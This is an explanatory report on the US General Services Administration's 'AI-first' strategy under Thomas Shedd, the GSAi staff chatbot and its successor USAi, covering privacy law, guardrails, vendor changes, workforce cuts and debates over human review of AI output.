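# The General Services Administration's AI-first strategy and the GSAi chatbot

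## What did Thomas Shedd propose for the General Services Administration?

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US agency that manages federal buildings, purchasing and shared technology services for other agencies. In February 2025 Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer and the new head of GSA's technology arm, told staff that the agency would follow an "AI-first strategy". The plan was to automate GSA's internal work and supply AI tools to the rest of the government. In March 2025, while cutting jobs, GSA gave its employees a chatbot called GSAi. In August 2025 it opened a successor, USAi, to other federal agencies.

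Much of the government depends on GSA. In January 2025, GSA (2025) reported that its property covered more than 360 million rentable square feet and that it oversaw federal contracts for more than $110 billion in products and services. It had about 12,000 employees, according to *Two of Elon Musk’s top DOGE hires are a married couple*, an Associated Press investigation by Tau, Goodman and colleagues (2025). Steven Schooner, a law professor who studies government contracting, told them that GSA was "a choke point for all agencies" because it could in effect stop every civilian agency from buying anything.

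The GSA's technology arm, Technology Transformation Services (TTS), runs shared services such as Login.gov, which the public uses to sign in to government websites, and places its own technologists inside other agencies. In January 2025, MeriTalk, a government technology news site, listed 18F as a TTS programme. The 18F team helped agencies build and buy software. By 10 March, Fortune (2025) was reporting its closure under the new management.

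The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was behind the change of management. President Trump set up this cost-cutting effort in January 2025, and Elon Musk became its public face. DOGE took over the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology office created in 2014, which became the U.S. DOGE Service on Trump's first day. Zakrzewski and Siddiqui (2025) wrote in *The Washington Post* that Musk's allies were also running GSA, and they described TTS as one part of an apparent attempt to take control of the government's technology.

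Shedd was one of those allies. GSA announced his appointment on 24 January 2025, describing him as a mechanical engineer who had spent eight years at Tesla building software for vehicle and battery factories. His financial disclosure, reproduced in ProPublica's *Thomas Shedd*, lists his last job at Tesla as manager of software integration. He led TTS for about a year and then became a senior adviser on fraud prevention, a move GSA announced in *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*.

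Stephen Ehikian, who ranked above Shedd, was GSA's deputy administrator and acting administrator from the first day of the new administration, according to an email quoted in Federal News Network's *GSA’s new leadership mostly comes from tech, finance sectors*. Ehikian was a Silicon Valley executive who had experience introducing AI tools, and Tau and colleagues reported that he too wanted AI to automate many of GSA's functions.

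These tools use large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This ability lets them draft, summarise, answer questions and write computer code. The simplest way to use one is through a chatbot, where a person types a request and the program replies in ordinary language. GSAi is a chatbot, and FedScoop reported that it drew on models from Anthropic and Meta.

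### The meeting of 3 February 2025

Shedd presented the plan to TTS staff on a call on Monday 3 February. *Wired* reported on it first, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. 404 Media's *Things Are Going to Get Intense* then published long extracts from audio of the full meeting, and Zakrzewski and Siddiqui obtained recordings of that call and a second one on Wednesday 5 February, so most of the plan is recorded in Shedd's own words. There is less evidence of how staff reacted. One employee, speaking anonymously to 404 Media, called the reaction across 18F and TTS "pretty unanimously negative".

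For several days before the call, Shedd and a group of young advisers, some of whom would not give their surnames, had been asking employees to describe a recent technical success and, in some cases, to show their code. Staff also had until that Thursday to accept the government's offer of paid resignation. Shedd began the call by saying that the workforce needed to be smaller, and gave this as the reason for the technology. On the recording, he said that many programmes would still have to exist as the government shrank, which he called a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". He also said that GSA should set an example for other agencies in its use of AI.

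Shedd's most concrete proposal was to make AI coding agents available to all agencies. A coding agent uses a language model to write and change software over several steps from an instruction, whereas a chatbot would only suggest code for a person to copy. In the recording, Shedd named no product, budget or date, and he mentioned the agents as an example of work he was seeking people to do.

404 Media also reported that the agents would learn in part from existing government contracts. This is the outlet's paraphrase, and the published quotations do not support it. In them, Shedd mentions coding agents in one sentence and contract analysis in the next, as separate projects. Zakrzewski and Siddiqui, who had a recording of the same meeting, also describe two projects. It seems quite possible that the training claim came from conflating the two.

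The anonymous employee told 404 Media that training on contracts would be a red flag because Musk's companies hold billions of dollars' worth of them. That objection carries weight only if someone planned such training, but the employee also raised a security worry that doesn't depend on it. Government programmers already guard against foreign adversaries who try to plant hidden entry points in their software, and AI-written code might introduce weaknesses by accident or because an attacker had manipulated the tool.

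The contracts project was simpler. Shedd wanted "a centralized place to put contracts so we can run analysis on those contracts", first within GSA and then more broadly. Zakrzewski and Siddiqui add that AI would do the analysis. Tau and colleagues, working from a transcript, report that Shedd wanted to see more easily which contracts the government could eliminate. The idea is not unusual for an agency that handles other agencies' purchasing, and a searchable store of contracts would be useful even to an administration with no interest in cuts.

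According to unnamed sources cited by *Wired*, Shedd also believed that AI could automate much of the government's finance work, and he wanted a central repository of federal data. The extracts that 404 Media published show his general enthusiasm for automation but contain nothing specific about finance. They also contain no plan for a repository of all federal data; the closest proposals in them are the contracts store and connecting Login.gov to other agencies' systems. He may have said more in parts of the call that nobody has quoted. These are still the least certain parts of the plan, and the data repository would have been by far the largest part.

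*Wired* also reported that Shedd wanted GSA, with TTS at its centre, to operate like a "startup software company". The recordings show what he meant. He told staff that he would have preferred to take six months to understand each department and project, but that GSA and the wider government were in "extreme bankruptcy mode". When employees disputed this, he said that GSA was on course to lose $200 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and that a private company's shareholders would be demanding immediate cuts. Zakrzewski and Siddiqui could not establish where the figure came from, or how an agency funded by public appropriations could make a loss in the business sense. In the transcript that Tau and colleagues obtained, he said the goal was to "move fast and make changes".

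This meant employees would have to work harder and in person, though many in the unit lived far from any major government office. When someone asked whether the law on working more than 40 hours a week would change, Shedd said it was unclear and referred the question to human resources.

### The Login.gov exchange

The sharpest disagreement on the call was about Login.gov. GSA collects an email address from each Login.gov user and may collect other personal information, depending on what they use the service for (GSA, 2026). To check identities, Login.gov has relied on LexisNexis, a commercial data broker that compares what users enter with its own records.

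Shedd pointed out that Login.gov could not access the information the government held about people, and that it had no connection to Social Security or any other government system. He wanted the agencies with that information to provide secure application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs call one another. Login.gov could then use them "to further identify individuals and detect and prevent fraud". He admitted that this was not easy and argued that only an internal team could take it on. The plan would also have changed what the government told the public, since it was assuring users on Login.gov's help pages at the time that their accounts held no information about their Social Security benefits.

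In the question session, a facilitator read out an employee's written objection that having Login.gov aggregate data in this way was "an illegal task", because the Privacy Act forbids agencies to share personal information without consent. Shedd answered that people would give their consent as part of logging in. He called the idea a vision that still needed work and clarification. He acknowledged that the team might hit a roadblock, but said "we still should push forward and see what we can do."

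The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to any "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier. GSA (2024) acknowledged in a Federal Register notice that Login.gov is such a system. According to the Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), an agency generally may not disclose a record from the system to any person or to another agency unless the individual concerned has requested this in writing or given prior written consent.

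The Justice Department's *"Routine Uses" And Exemptions* lists the Act's twelve exceptions. The one that matters most to Shedd's idea is "routine use", which lets an agency share records without asking each person if the purpose is compatible with the one for which it collected them and if it has published that use in the Federal Register. The other exceptions cover staff of the agency who need a record for their duties, releases that the Freedom of Information Act requires, statistical research, and emergencies that threaten someone's health or safety. They also allow disclosure to the Census Bureau, the National Archives, law enforcement agencies that make a proper request, Congress, the government's auditors, the courts and, for debts, credit reporting agencies.

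The employee was right about the general rule, but "illegal" was too strong for the project as a whole. Consent is one of the lawful routes, and Shedd named it, but his answer left harder questions open. The information would flow from Social Security to GSA, so the Social Security Administration would have to hold the consent or publish the routine use, and Shedd had no authority over that agency. A user who agrees to an identity check when logging in has not obviously agreed to a search for fraud as well. People who need the account to reach their benefits are also not very free to refuse. A lawful version was still possible, but it depended on design choices that nobody had yet made, and in the published extracts Shedd seems content to begin without them.

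### What GSA was already doing

Some of the plan predated Shedd. At a later staff meeting, which was recorded, he told employees that one part, the contracts project, had been in motion before he and his colleagues arrived.

GSA was also working with language models before Shedd joined. According to an archived GSA post, the agency was among the first in the government to give its employees a policy on public tools of this kind, and it then started a staff pilot that it was already expanding. It released a broader directive on the use of AI on 7 June 2024, according to its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024). The plan, from September 2024, describes staff trying out AI chatbots, custom software development and general productivity tools in "sandboxes", which are test environments closed off from live systems. GSA also had a central platform for its own data. Zachary Whitman,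 GSA's chief AI officer, was in charge of much of this work at that time.

A chatbot for GSA's staff therefore followed naturally from work in progress, and probably would have come in some form under any leadership. Shedd's proposals for coding agents at every agency and a link between Login.gov and Social Security went well beyond what GSA had been testing. He also gave a new reason for automation, presenting it as the way to keep programmes running after many employees had gone. Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*, recalls that the first aim of GSA's pilots was "drudge reduction", meaning that AI would take over repetitive tasks so that employees could spend their time on more valuable ones.

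GSA appears never to have published a written version of Shedd's strategy, although one may exist. Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, believed Shedd had mentioned an "AI Strategy Document" on the 3 February call and requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. GSA acknowledged the request, sent a response letter and closed the case. *AI Document (General Services Administration)* (Koebler, 2025), the public file of the correspondence, lists the request as "Rejected".

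GSA published an AI strategy on 30 September 2025, which Whitman prepared in response to a White House budget office memorandum asking agencies for such plans. The strategy overlaps in part with Shedd's proposals, including AI tools that carry out a chain of tasks for contracting officers, but it also sets out review boards, risk assessments and testing requirements that the published extracts from the February call do not mention. The agency's formal rules also build on those in place before Shedd arrived, as the directive that GSA (2025) signed on 4 November updates one from June 2024.

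## How was GSAi built, and what was it allowed to do?

GSA staff were already working on a chatbot when Shedd arrived in January 2025. *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that unnamed sources told *Wired* that the tool had been in development for months by early March and that DOGE had greatly accelerated its release.

### From pilot to release

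GSA had practical reasons to build its own tool. Its earlier policy on public language models required the security office to block them on the agency's network and devices, and to set up a way to approve access for individuals and groups. GSA also monitored staff traffic to these sites. When it announced the chatbot, GSA said it had built the tool in response to staff feedback and concerns that commercial tools might not meet the government's security and privacy requirements.

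*Wired* reported that GSA had considered Google's Gemini and decided against it. In FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*, an anonymous agency official said GSA did not want to depend on a single vendor, which could explain the decision. However, when GSA studied its employees' use of AI that spring, it counted two Gemini products among the tools available to them, and FedScoop reported that GSAi itself offered Google models by August.

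About 150 employees had access to GSAi in a February pilot, and on 7 March *Wired* put the number at 1,500. GSA had 13,113 employees on 30 April 2025, or 11,452 without those who had accepted the paid resignation offer, so 1,500 people would be between 11% and 13% of the workforce. The true share in early March may have been slightly lower, since GSA was cutting jobs in the weeks before the April count. GSA officially announced the tool on 20 March, according to MeriTalk, and encouraged all staff to try it.

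*Wired* presented GSAi as something DOGE had deployed. GSA's announcement doesn't mention DOGE and describes GSAi as an in-house product. The official who spoke to FedScoop said that staff from TTS and GSA's IT office had helped build it. GSA's later profile, *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*, credits the same two offices. It also describes two early-career fellows who helped turn the prototype into a finished product, one of them by stabilising existing code.

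Both accounts could be true, since GSA's own technologists could have written the software while Musk's allies, who by then ran both TTS and the agency, decided how fast to release it. The claim that DOGE hurried the release comes only from unnamed sources, but it is plausible because access grew tenfold within about a month of the pilot.

### What happened to a prompt

In March 2025, GSA employees could type a request, such as for help with talking points, into a page much like ChatGPT's. According to Nolan, GSAi used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, with different models for different tasks. Users could also choose a model, but GSA found that 82% of those who tried the chatbot in its first five weeks of general release used only the default.

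The official told FedScoop that the system had safety controls to stop people from sharing personal and sensitive information, but the article does not describe how they worked. Such filters usually search for recognisable patterns, such as the nine digits of a Social Security number. They are much worse at catching a confidential draft, which looks like any other text, so GSA also had to rely on a written rule.

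The models ran on what FedScoop calls a managed model service, in which a cloud company operates the models and the customer pays to use them. MeriTalk adds that all of this took place within GSA's own infrastructure. These descriptions suggest that GSA rented the models inside its own secured cloud account and did not send prompts to Anthropic or Meta. GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, which covers the successor platform, states explicitly that the vendors cannot see prompts, responses or uploaded documents.

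GSA had also blocked the models from accessing its internal knowledge bases. A model could use only its training and what the employee had typed, so it could not look up a contract or an internal policy. This made leaks less likely. *Wired*'s sources said DOGE eventually wanted to use the chatbot to analyse contracts and procurement data, which would have required connecting it to that data first.

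GSA kept a log of the prompts.

### The rules for staff

In an internal memo that *Wired* obtained, GSA suggested using the chatbot to draft emails, create talking points, summarise text and write code. GSA also told employees not to enter personally identifiable information or "federal nonpublic information". The definition of the latter, which Nolan quotes, covered work products, emails, photos, videos, audio and conversations that were internal to GSA or were part of a decision still in progress.

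Read literally, this rule prohibited much of what the memo suggested. Employees could still ask the chatbot to write a new email or summarise a published report, but they could not paste in an email they were answering or a draft from their own office. GSA seems to have relaxed the rule within a few months, because the strategy it published that September lists summarising meeting notes as an ordinary use of the chatbot.

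The official also told FedScoop that staff were not supposed to use the tool to make official agency decisions. That rule is harder to enforce than a ban on pasting in certain data. A contracting officer could ask which of two approaches was better and adopt the answer, and neither a filter nor a log would show how much the chatbot had influenced her decision.

GSA logged the chatbot's prompts but did not classify the conversations as federal records, according to the same official. Agencies must preserve records of their official business and can destroy them only on an approved schedule. A blanket classification treats a request to tidy up a paragraph, which is probably not worth keeping, the same as a long exchange in which an employee works out a policy, which is a harder case. The National Archives, which oversees federal records, has since accepted in a memo that agencies can use some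 AI without creating records, according to a 2026 FedScoop headline. That supports GSA's position for some conversations, but not necessarily all.

### How GSAi became USAi

GSA had wanted from the start to share the chatbot with other agencies, and said in its March announcement that it was working towards this.

In June 2025, journalists found an unfinished website and its code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump’s Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government* describes the discovery. TTS was building a platform at AI.gov and planned to launch it on 4 July. The platform would have a chatbot, an API connecting to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a feature that showed how much a government team was using AI. The code also referred to Meta's models and to Bedrock, Amazon's managed service for running language models.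 GSA took the page down, according to TechRadar's *Trump administration AI plans apparently leaked on GitHub*.

The platform opened about six weeks late and at a different address, USAi.gov. *GSA Launches Generative AI Platform For Federal Agencies* (Lyskawa, 2025) dates the launch to 14 August. It was almost certainly the same project. The draft of AI.gov advertised "Three powerful AI tools. One integrated platform", and GSA still used almost the same slogan on the USAi home page in November 2026.

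USAi was optional, although 404 Media had written that Shedd was pushing for AI tools that the rest of the government would be required to use. GSA presented it as an "evaluation suite" where agencies could try models before deciding what to buy. It was free until GSA introduced charges in September 2026. Agencies joined a six-month trial by signing a memorandum of understanding, and GSA set up a separate environment for each. Nobody had briefed the agencies' chief AI officers by the afternoon before the launch, according to an unnamed person in FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*.

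According to the same article, a model had to pass tests before GSA offered it. One checked safety, for example whether the model produced hate speech, and another measured how well it answered questions. GSA also had testers try to break the model's safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. At launch the platform had models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Much of the concern about GSA's plans involved Musk's business interests, but the platform did not have Grok, the model from his company xAI.

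USAi consists of a chatbot, an API and a management console, which carry different risks. GSAi already had all three by that summer, according to remarks by Whitman that MeriTalk reported.

**Chat** lets an employee question several companies' models from one page. GSA adds its own guardrails and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with every request. According to GSA's *API documentation*, these include redirecting conversations on polarising topics and protecting personal information. They also tell the model that it is "not an expert in government policies" and should give only general guidance on them. Yet GSA's September strategy lists finding policy guidance as one of the chatbot's uses.

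**The API** lets an agency's software call a model directly. FedTech (2025) reports that Whitman's team intended it for automated work, such as processing large amounts of data, rather than for "human-in-the-loop" use, in which a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Most of Chat's protections do not apply to it. In November 2025 GSA told developers that the API had no guardrails beyond those of the model providers. A year later GSA had added automatic filtering for OpenAI's and xAI's models, but not for Google's, Anthropic's or Meta's, and its *API Documentation* still made each agency's team fully responsible for the security and safety of what it built. GSA now also advises developers to require meaningful human review before outputs drive consequential decisions, to enforce restrictions in code instead of trusting the system prompt, and to build in a quick way to switch the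 system off.

**The console** is for administrators, who use it to control access, compare models and see how much their staff use the platform.

USAi also made each agency responsible for deciding what counts as a federal record. The system logs each user's prompts, the responses, uploaded files, location and clicks. Under the privacy policy, administrators at the user's own agency can see the logs of prompts and responses for a limited time before the system automatically deletes them, so an agency that decides too late could lose material it was required to keep. The administrators' access also means employees have less privacy than a chat window might suggest.

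### The strategy of September 2025

Whitman's strategy of 30 September 2025 sorts GSA's own uses of AI into three tiers, mainly by how deeply they reach into the agency's systems:

| Tier | How staff or systems reach the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Through the USAi chatbot | Summarising meeting notes |
| 2 | Through the API, from inside an agency application | Drafting procurement language |
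| 3 | Through AI built into existing systems | Matching faces to verify identity on Login.gov |

How strictly GSA reviews a system depends on whether it considers the use "high-impact" because of its potential risks to individuals or businesses, not on the system's tier. Tier 3 includes both face matching, which can affect whether a member of the public gets into an account, and software that sorts help-desk tickets.

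Two bodies make these judgements. The AI Oversight Committee, with members from ten offices including the legal and civil rights offices, reviews every request to use AI. The Evidence-Based Data Governance Executive (EDGE) Board sits above the committee, decides how much risk the agency will accept, and approves high-impact uses. The deputy administrator chairs the board, which has about twenty senior officials. Its members included the director of TTS, who was then Shedd.

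Before GSA puts a high-impact system into use, the system's owner must write an impact statement and a plan for testing it in realistic conditions, and an independent reviewer must evaluate it. Once the system is running, the owner must monitor it, have people regularly check its decisions, and tell the public about it in plain language. If a system breaks the rules, the board can order its shutdown. Staff then cut off access, secure or destroy the data, and review what went wrong.

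The process is fairly demanding on paper, but its weak point is independence. The chief AI officer or someone he appoints carries out the "independent" evaluation, and the same officer can waive requirements that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. In September 2025 that officer was Whitman, who was also the public face of USAi and co-chaired the board. Waivers also need the board's approval, and GSA must report them to the White House budget office within 30 days. GSA had issued none when it published the plan. It has since updated the underlying directive, most recently on 11 March 2026, to incorporate a newer White House memorandum (GSA (2026)).

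### Which models were on offer in 2026

GSA has replaced almost every model since the first release. The table compares the three models Nolan listed in March 2025 with those in GSA's documentation for the USAi API in November 2025 and November 2026.

| Company | GSAi, March 2025 | USAi API, November 2025 | USAi API, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
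| Meta | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Google | None | Gemini | Gemini 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash |
| OpenAI | None | None listed | Ten models, including GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol |
| xAI | None | None | Grok 4, 4.3 and 4.6 |

The API documentation did not cover everything on the platform in 2025, since GSA was featuring OpenAI's GPT-4.1 elsewhere on the USAi site that November. An individual agency may have fewer models than the 2026 list shows. The newer pages also use "SI" where the older ones used "AI". This probably reflects a wider change in official vocabulary, since the Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to a headline accompanying GovCIO's *GSA Positions Itself as a Federal AI ‘Enabler,’ CAIO Says*.

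The table does not show a break of about five weeks in the supply of Anthropic's models. The company had objected to the military using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump responded by ordering all federal agencies to stop using its technology. On 27 February 2026 GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and from the Multiple Award Schedule, the government's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that GSA also ended Anthropic's deal under OneGov, its programme of government-wide purchasing agreements.

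On 26 March a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction pausing the president's order. GSA withdrew its announcement on 3 April and said it would restore Anthropic's technology, including in GSA Chat, its staff chatbot (GSA, 2026). On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including a challenge to GSA's own order to stop using the company's products, MeriTalk reported. A separate case over the Pentagon's restrictions was then still pending in Washington. By 27 October GSA had agreed to a new OneGov deal for Claude (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

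The episode tested GSA's early decision not to depend on one vendor. USAi uses the same request format for every company's models, so a developer who loses access to Claude can switch by changing the model's name in the code. The replacement may respond differently and needs testing. If the president had given the same order in March 2025, during GSAi's first weeks, its users would have had only Llama 3.2.

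## Could AI do the work of the staff who were being cut?

In March 2025, AI could not do the work of the staff GSA was cutting. GSAi had no access to the agency's files, and staff were not supposed to use it to make official decisions. By late 2026, AI tools could do much more of the paperwork, but GSA was hiring again to replace people it had lost.

Coverage of the chatbot often did not distinguish between three claims that need different evidence: that AI helps existing employees, that it makes up for employees who have left, and that it justifies removing employees. A tool that saves someone an hour a week may not help cover for a missing colleague, and even if it can do some of the colleague's tasks, that does not make the job unnecessary.

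### Who made each claim

GSA's leaders said publicly from the start that AI would help existing staff. In GSA's March 2025 announcement, Ehikian said that using generative AI in government work was "akin to giving a personal computer to every worker". Whitman expressed the same idea with the phrase "drudge reduction". That July, Ehikian told a conference that the tools were "not about eliminating workers", according to Government Executive's *GSA plans to optimize operations following cost-cutting, agency head says* (2025). Personal computers helped most office workers but also eliminated typing pools, so Ehikian's comparison is fair but not entirely reassuring.

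But on the February recording, Shedd presented automation as the way to keep programmes running with fewer people. In an August 2025 interview, republished as Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025), Gregory Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for lost employees. More than 148,000 civil servants had left since January. The job he described for AI was narrower, however. He wanted it to collect the information a person needs and present it quickly, so that the person could decide.

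No GSA official seems to have said publicly that AI justified removing staff. WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future* comes closest, citing unnamed sources who said Shedd believed much of the work at TTS and across the government could be automated. That is a belief about what the technology can do, but he was speaking to people he had just told that the workforce must shrink, so they had good reason to connect automation with the cuts.

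Journalists also connected the chatbot to the firings. Gizmodo presented the replacement as fact in a March 2025 headline, *DOGE is replacing fired workers with a chatbot*, and Nolan suggested that the chatbot "could be a way to justify the spate of firings". Outside the GSA, the chief information officer of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, has said openly that he expects AI to reduce his agency's workforce, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*.

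### The cuts and the reasons for them

GSA was cutting jobs before most of its employees could use the chatbot. Citing anonymous officials, NPR (2025) reported on 11 February that GSA had told staff to expect deep cuts. The agency dismissed more than 1,000 people that month, according to current and former employees cited by Nolan. By 10 March it had closed 18F, a team of 90 to 100 researchers, designers and product managers, and laid off many others in TTS. By July at least 2,100 employees across GSA had accepted the paid resignation offer.

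The Public Buildings Service, which manages federal offices and courthouses, lost the most people. In February 2025 an official email announced that 3,557 positions there, about 63% of the workforce, would be cut, according to GlobeSt's *After mass firings GSA looks to rehire staff* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the service actually shrank by less, 45% between September 2024 and November 2025, according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026).

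No published document appears to show that GSA cut a job because GSAi could do it. Officials gave other reasons. The email said the buildings cuts reflected a "meaningful consolidation of space", which would need less support. Ehikian spoke of moving people from lower-productivity roles to more productive ones in the private sector, and Shedd talked about money. Officials also told GAO that the buildings service did no workforce planning before the cuts, so it seems very unlikely that anyone had compared its jobs with what a chatbot could do. GSA was not gathering the evidence for such a comparison either. The official who spoke to FedScoop in March 2025 stressed that the agency was measuring adoption, not hours or workers saved.

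Managers may still have cut more freely because they expected automation to fill the gaps. Shedd's remarks suggest that he did expect it.

GSA's figures suggest that automation has replaced only a small part of the work done by the staff who were cut. In June 2026, deputy administrator Michael Lynch said automation had freed about 400,000 hours, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). A full-time employee works roughly 2,080 hours a year, so this equals about 190 jobs, assuming that GSA saves the same hours every year. The buildings service alone lost more than 2,500 people, or over five million hours a year. The saved hours are also spread in small amounts across the agency, so they can't easily cover all the duties of a building manager who leaves. Lynch counted another 500,000 hours from employees identifying tasks that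 GSA could drop or simplify, but much of that may not require AI.

Lynch shifts between describing AI as a help to staff and as a way to make up for lost staff. In Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026), he says the aim is to "not replace people", and then that the time saved helps with "some of the workforce challenges we've had". He also says the smaller agency has not slowed down.

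Employees of the buildings service disagree. One told Government Executive anonymously that the service had lost nearly half its workforce "but retained 100% of the work". In the autumn of 2025 the service offered 400 laid-off employees their jobs back, and in April 2026 it announced plans to hire 400 people within six months. This is strong evidence that GSA cut too deeply, but weaker evidence about whether AI could do the work, because the vacancies that August included construction managers and building managers, whose jobs a chatbot could not do. The vacancies also included lease contracting officers, who are a more interesting case.

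### An illustration: buying cleaning services

Suppose GSA needs a cleaning contract for a federal building. Only the office's contracting officer, an official with written authority to sign government contracts, can commit the government to the purchase.

| Step | GSAi under its March 2025 rules | A tool connected to GSA's data through an API | Authorised official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the need | Suggest general questions to ask | Draft a description from building records and past contracts | Confirms what the building needs |
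| Research the market | Summarise public information that the officer pastes in | Compare past prices and suppliers | Decides whether the research is good enough |
| Write the request for bids | Suggest general wording | Draft the document and compile the relevant regulations | Approves and issues it |
| Compare the bids | Nothing, because the bids are not public | Extract prices, flag missing papers, suggest a ranking | Chooses the winner |
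| Award the contract | Nothing | Fill in the forms | Signs |
| Manage the contract | Draft a general letter | Check invoices against the contract | Accepts the work, changes or ends the contract |

Some of the tasks in the API column come from Whitman's September 2025 strategy, which lists drafting procurement language, summarising market research, compiling regulations and generating recommendations for contracting officers. The rest are tasks such a tool could plausibly do if GSA gave it the data.

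An official stays involved throughout the process, but the office might still need fewer officials. If paperwork takes up 60% of a contracting officer's week and a tool halves it, she gets 30% of her time back, and seven officers could in principle do the work of ten. A tool that only helps staff can therefore justify cuts even though it makes no decisions. This holds only if the seven still read what they sign. The suggested ranking of bids is the riskiest item in the table, because a busy officer may adopt it without checking it, and the tool would then in effect have made the decision.

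### Objections that weaken as models improve

A security expert who spoke to WIRED anonymously in February 2025 thought automating government was harder than it looked from outside. The expert said newcomers to a subject tend to dismiss the existing way of doing things as stupid until they discover how difficult the work is. Shedd gave this some support when he told TTS staff, in a recording obtained by 404 Media, that they had been doing the work for far longer than he had known their group existed.

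Some government work is simple, though, and the public suffers when agencies do it slowly. Pahlka (2024), a technologist who founded the civic technology group Code for America, told a Senate committee that people wait weeks or months for answers that depend on basic maths, which a computer could do in nanoseconds if it had permission to process the data. She was speaking more than a year before GSAi, and her example needs ordinary software more than a language model. Someone also has to work out the rules and connect the data first, and 18F existed to do that sort of work.

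The expert's warning applies less strongly now, because the models on USAi in late 2026 are far more capable than those in the first GSAi. They should better handle the unusual cases that make government work difficult, and should produce fewer hallucinations (plausible but false answers).

Better models help less with knowledge that nobody wrote down. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University researcher who worked in the Biden administration, told Barbaccia's interviewers that firing experts and then trying to replace their experience with AI "doesn't work". He thinks AI works well in government when employees lead its introduction. At the buildings service, about a third of the people who processed property disposals left, and officials told GAO that this made it uncertain whether properties had been properly vetted and approved. Searching the files with a model would not show whether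 an unrecorded check had been done.

The cuts also removed people whom agencies needed to adopt AI, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). About a quarter of the federal job listings that asked for AI skills dated from 2024 or later, so when the firings began, many of the recruits were still on probation and easier to dismiss. This is an inference from job listings, not a count of dismissals. A firmer figure comes from the IRS, which lost 63 employees working on AI to staff reductions, according to a GAO finding reported in FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026).

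Agencies can hire new specialists, perhaps with more current skills. The Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, has lost 33,000 employees since January 2025, among them nearly 2,200 IT managers and specialists. *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (Bracken, 2026) describes the department as recruiting again and relying heavily on Tech Force, which brings early-career technologists into government for two years. These hires should help, but two years is not long to learn how an agency works and then rebuild part of it.

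### The human in the loop

Agencies usually answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will review the output. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that such review had become "untenable", because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

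Rojas wanted staff to monitor the networks and AI tools continuously. He would give each AI agent access only to what its task required. He would let agents run alone only where the agency had a good framework for managing risk, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside.

These are sensible precautions against an agent that breaks into something or leaks data, but they do much less to catch one that stays within its permissions and gets the answer wrong. If a tool overlooked a valid bid for the cleaning contract, for example, the network traffic would look normal. Catching the mistake would take someone who knows about contracts and has time to read the file.

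Other officials still want human reviewers. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop, and said that anyone who gives a gun to a child remains responsible for the consequences. A Treasury administrator made a similar argument two weeks later. Neither explained where the reviewers would come from, a problem that Rojas deserves some credit for admitting.

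A partial answer is to review every consequential decision and only a sample of the routine ones. Better models would make this safer because they make fewer mistakes, but they could also make reviewers less careful, since people who rarely find errors tend to stop looking for them. An agency that has lost its experienced staff may not be able to tell which is happening.

### Objections that do not depend on capability

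The anonymous employee who told 404 Media about the hostile reaction to Shedd's plans complained less about the quality of AI than about what would happen to TTS. The employee expected the administration to take the people it wanted, after which "most of the organization will wither away". GSA closed 18F within about a month. Staff also had reason to distrust a chatbot that logged their prompts, because officials had told NPR that GSA was warning employees to expect keystroke monitoring.

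Brookings argues that presenting AI as a way to shrink the workforce made employees see it as a threat, and may have led some to quietly block useful projects. A better AI model would not calm that fear and might well increase it. But Lynch said that more than 300 employees applied for GSA Labs, a programme where 30 of them work on automation and workflow problems on top of their normal jobs. So not all employees were hostile to AI by 2026, although the most hostile may have left by then.

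Data security and the law raise separate problems. On 22 July 2025, about three weeks before USAi opened, a group of senators wrote to Shedd, GSA's chief information officer David Shive, and Amy Gleason of DOGE about the platform, which they knew as AI.gov. In the letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2025), they accepted that AI could improve public services but warned that leaks of Social Security or passport numbers could lead to identity theft or lost benefits. They asked:

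- whether the platform would replace any federal employees, public services or websites
- how GSA would test and monitor it, and protect against bias
- whether GSA would use AI to write its code, and with what safeguards
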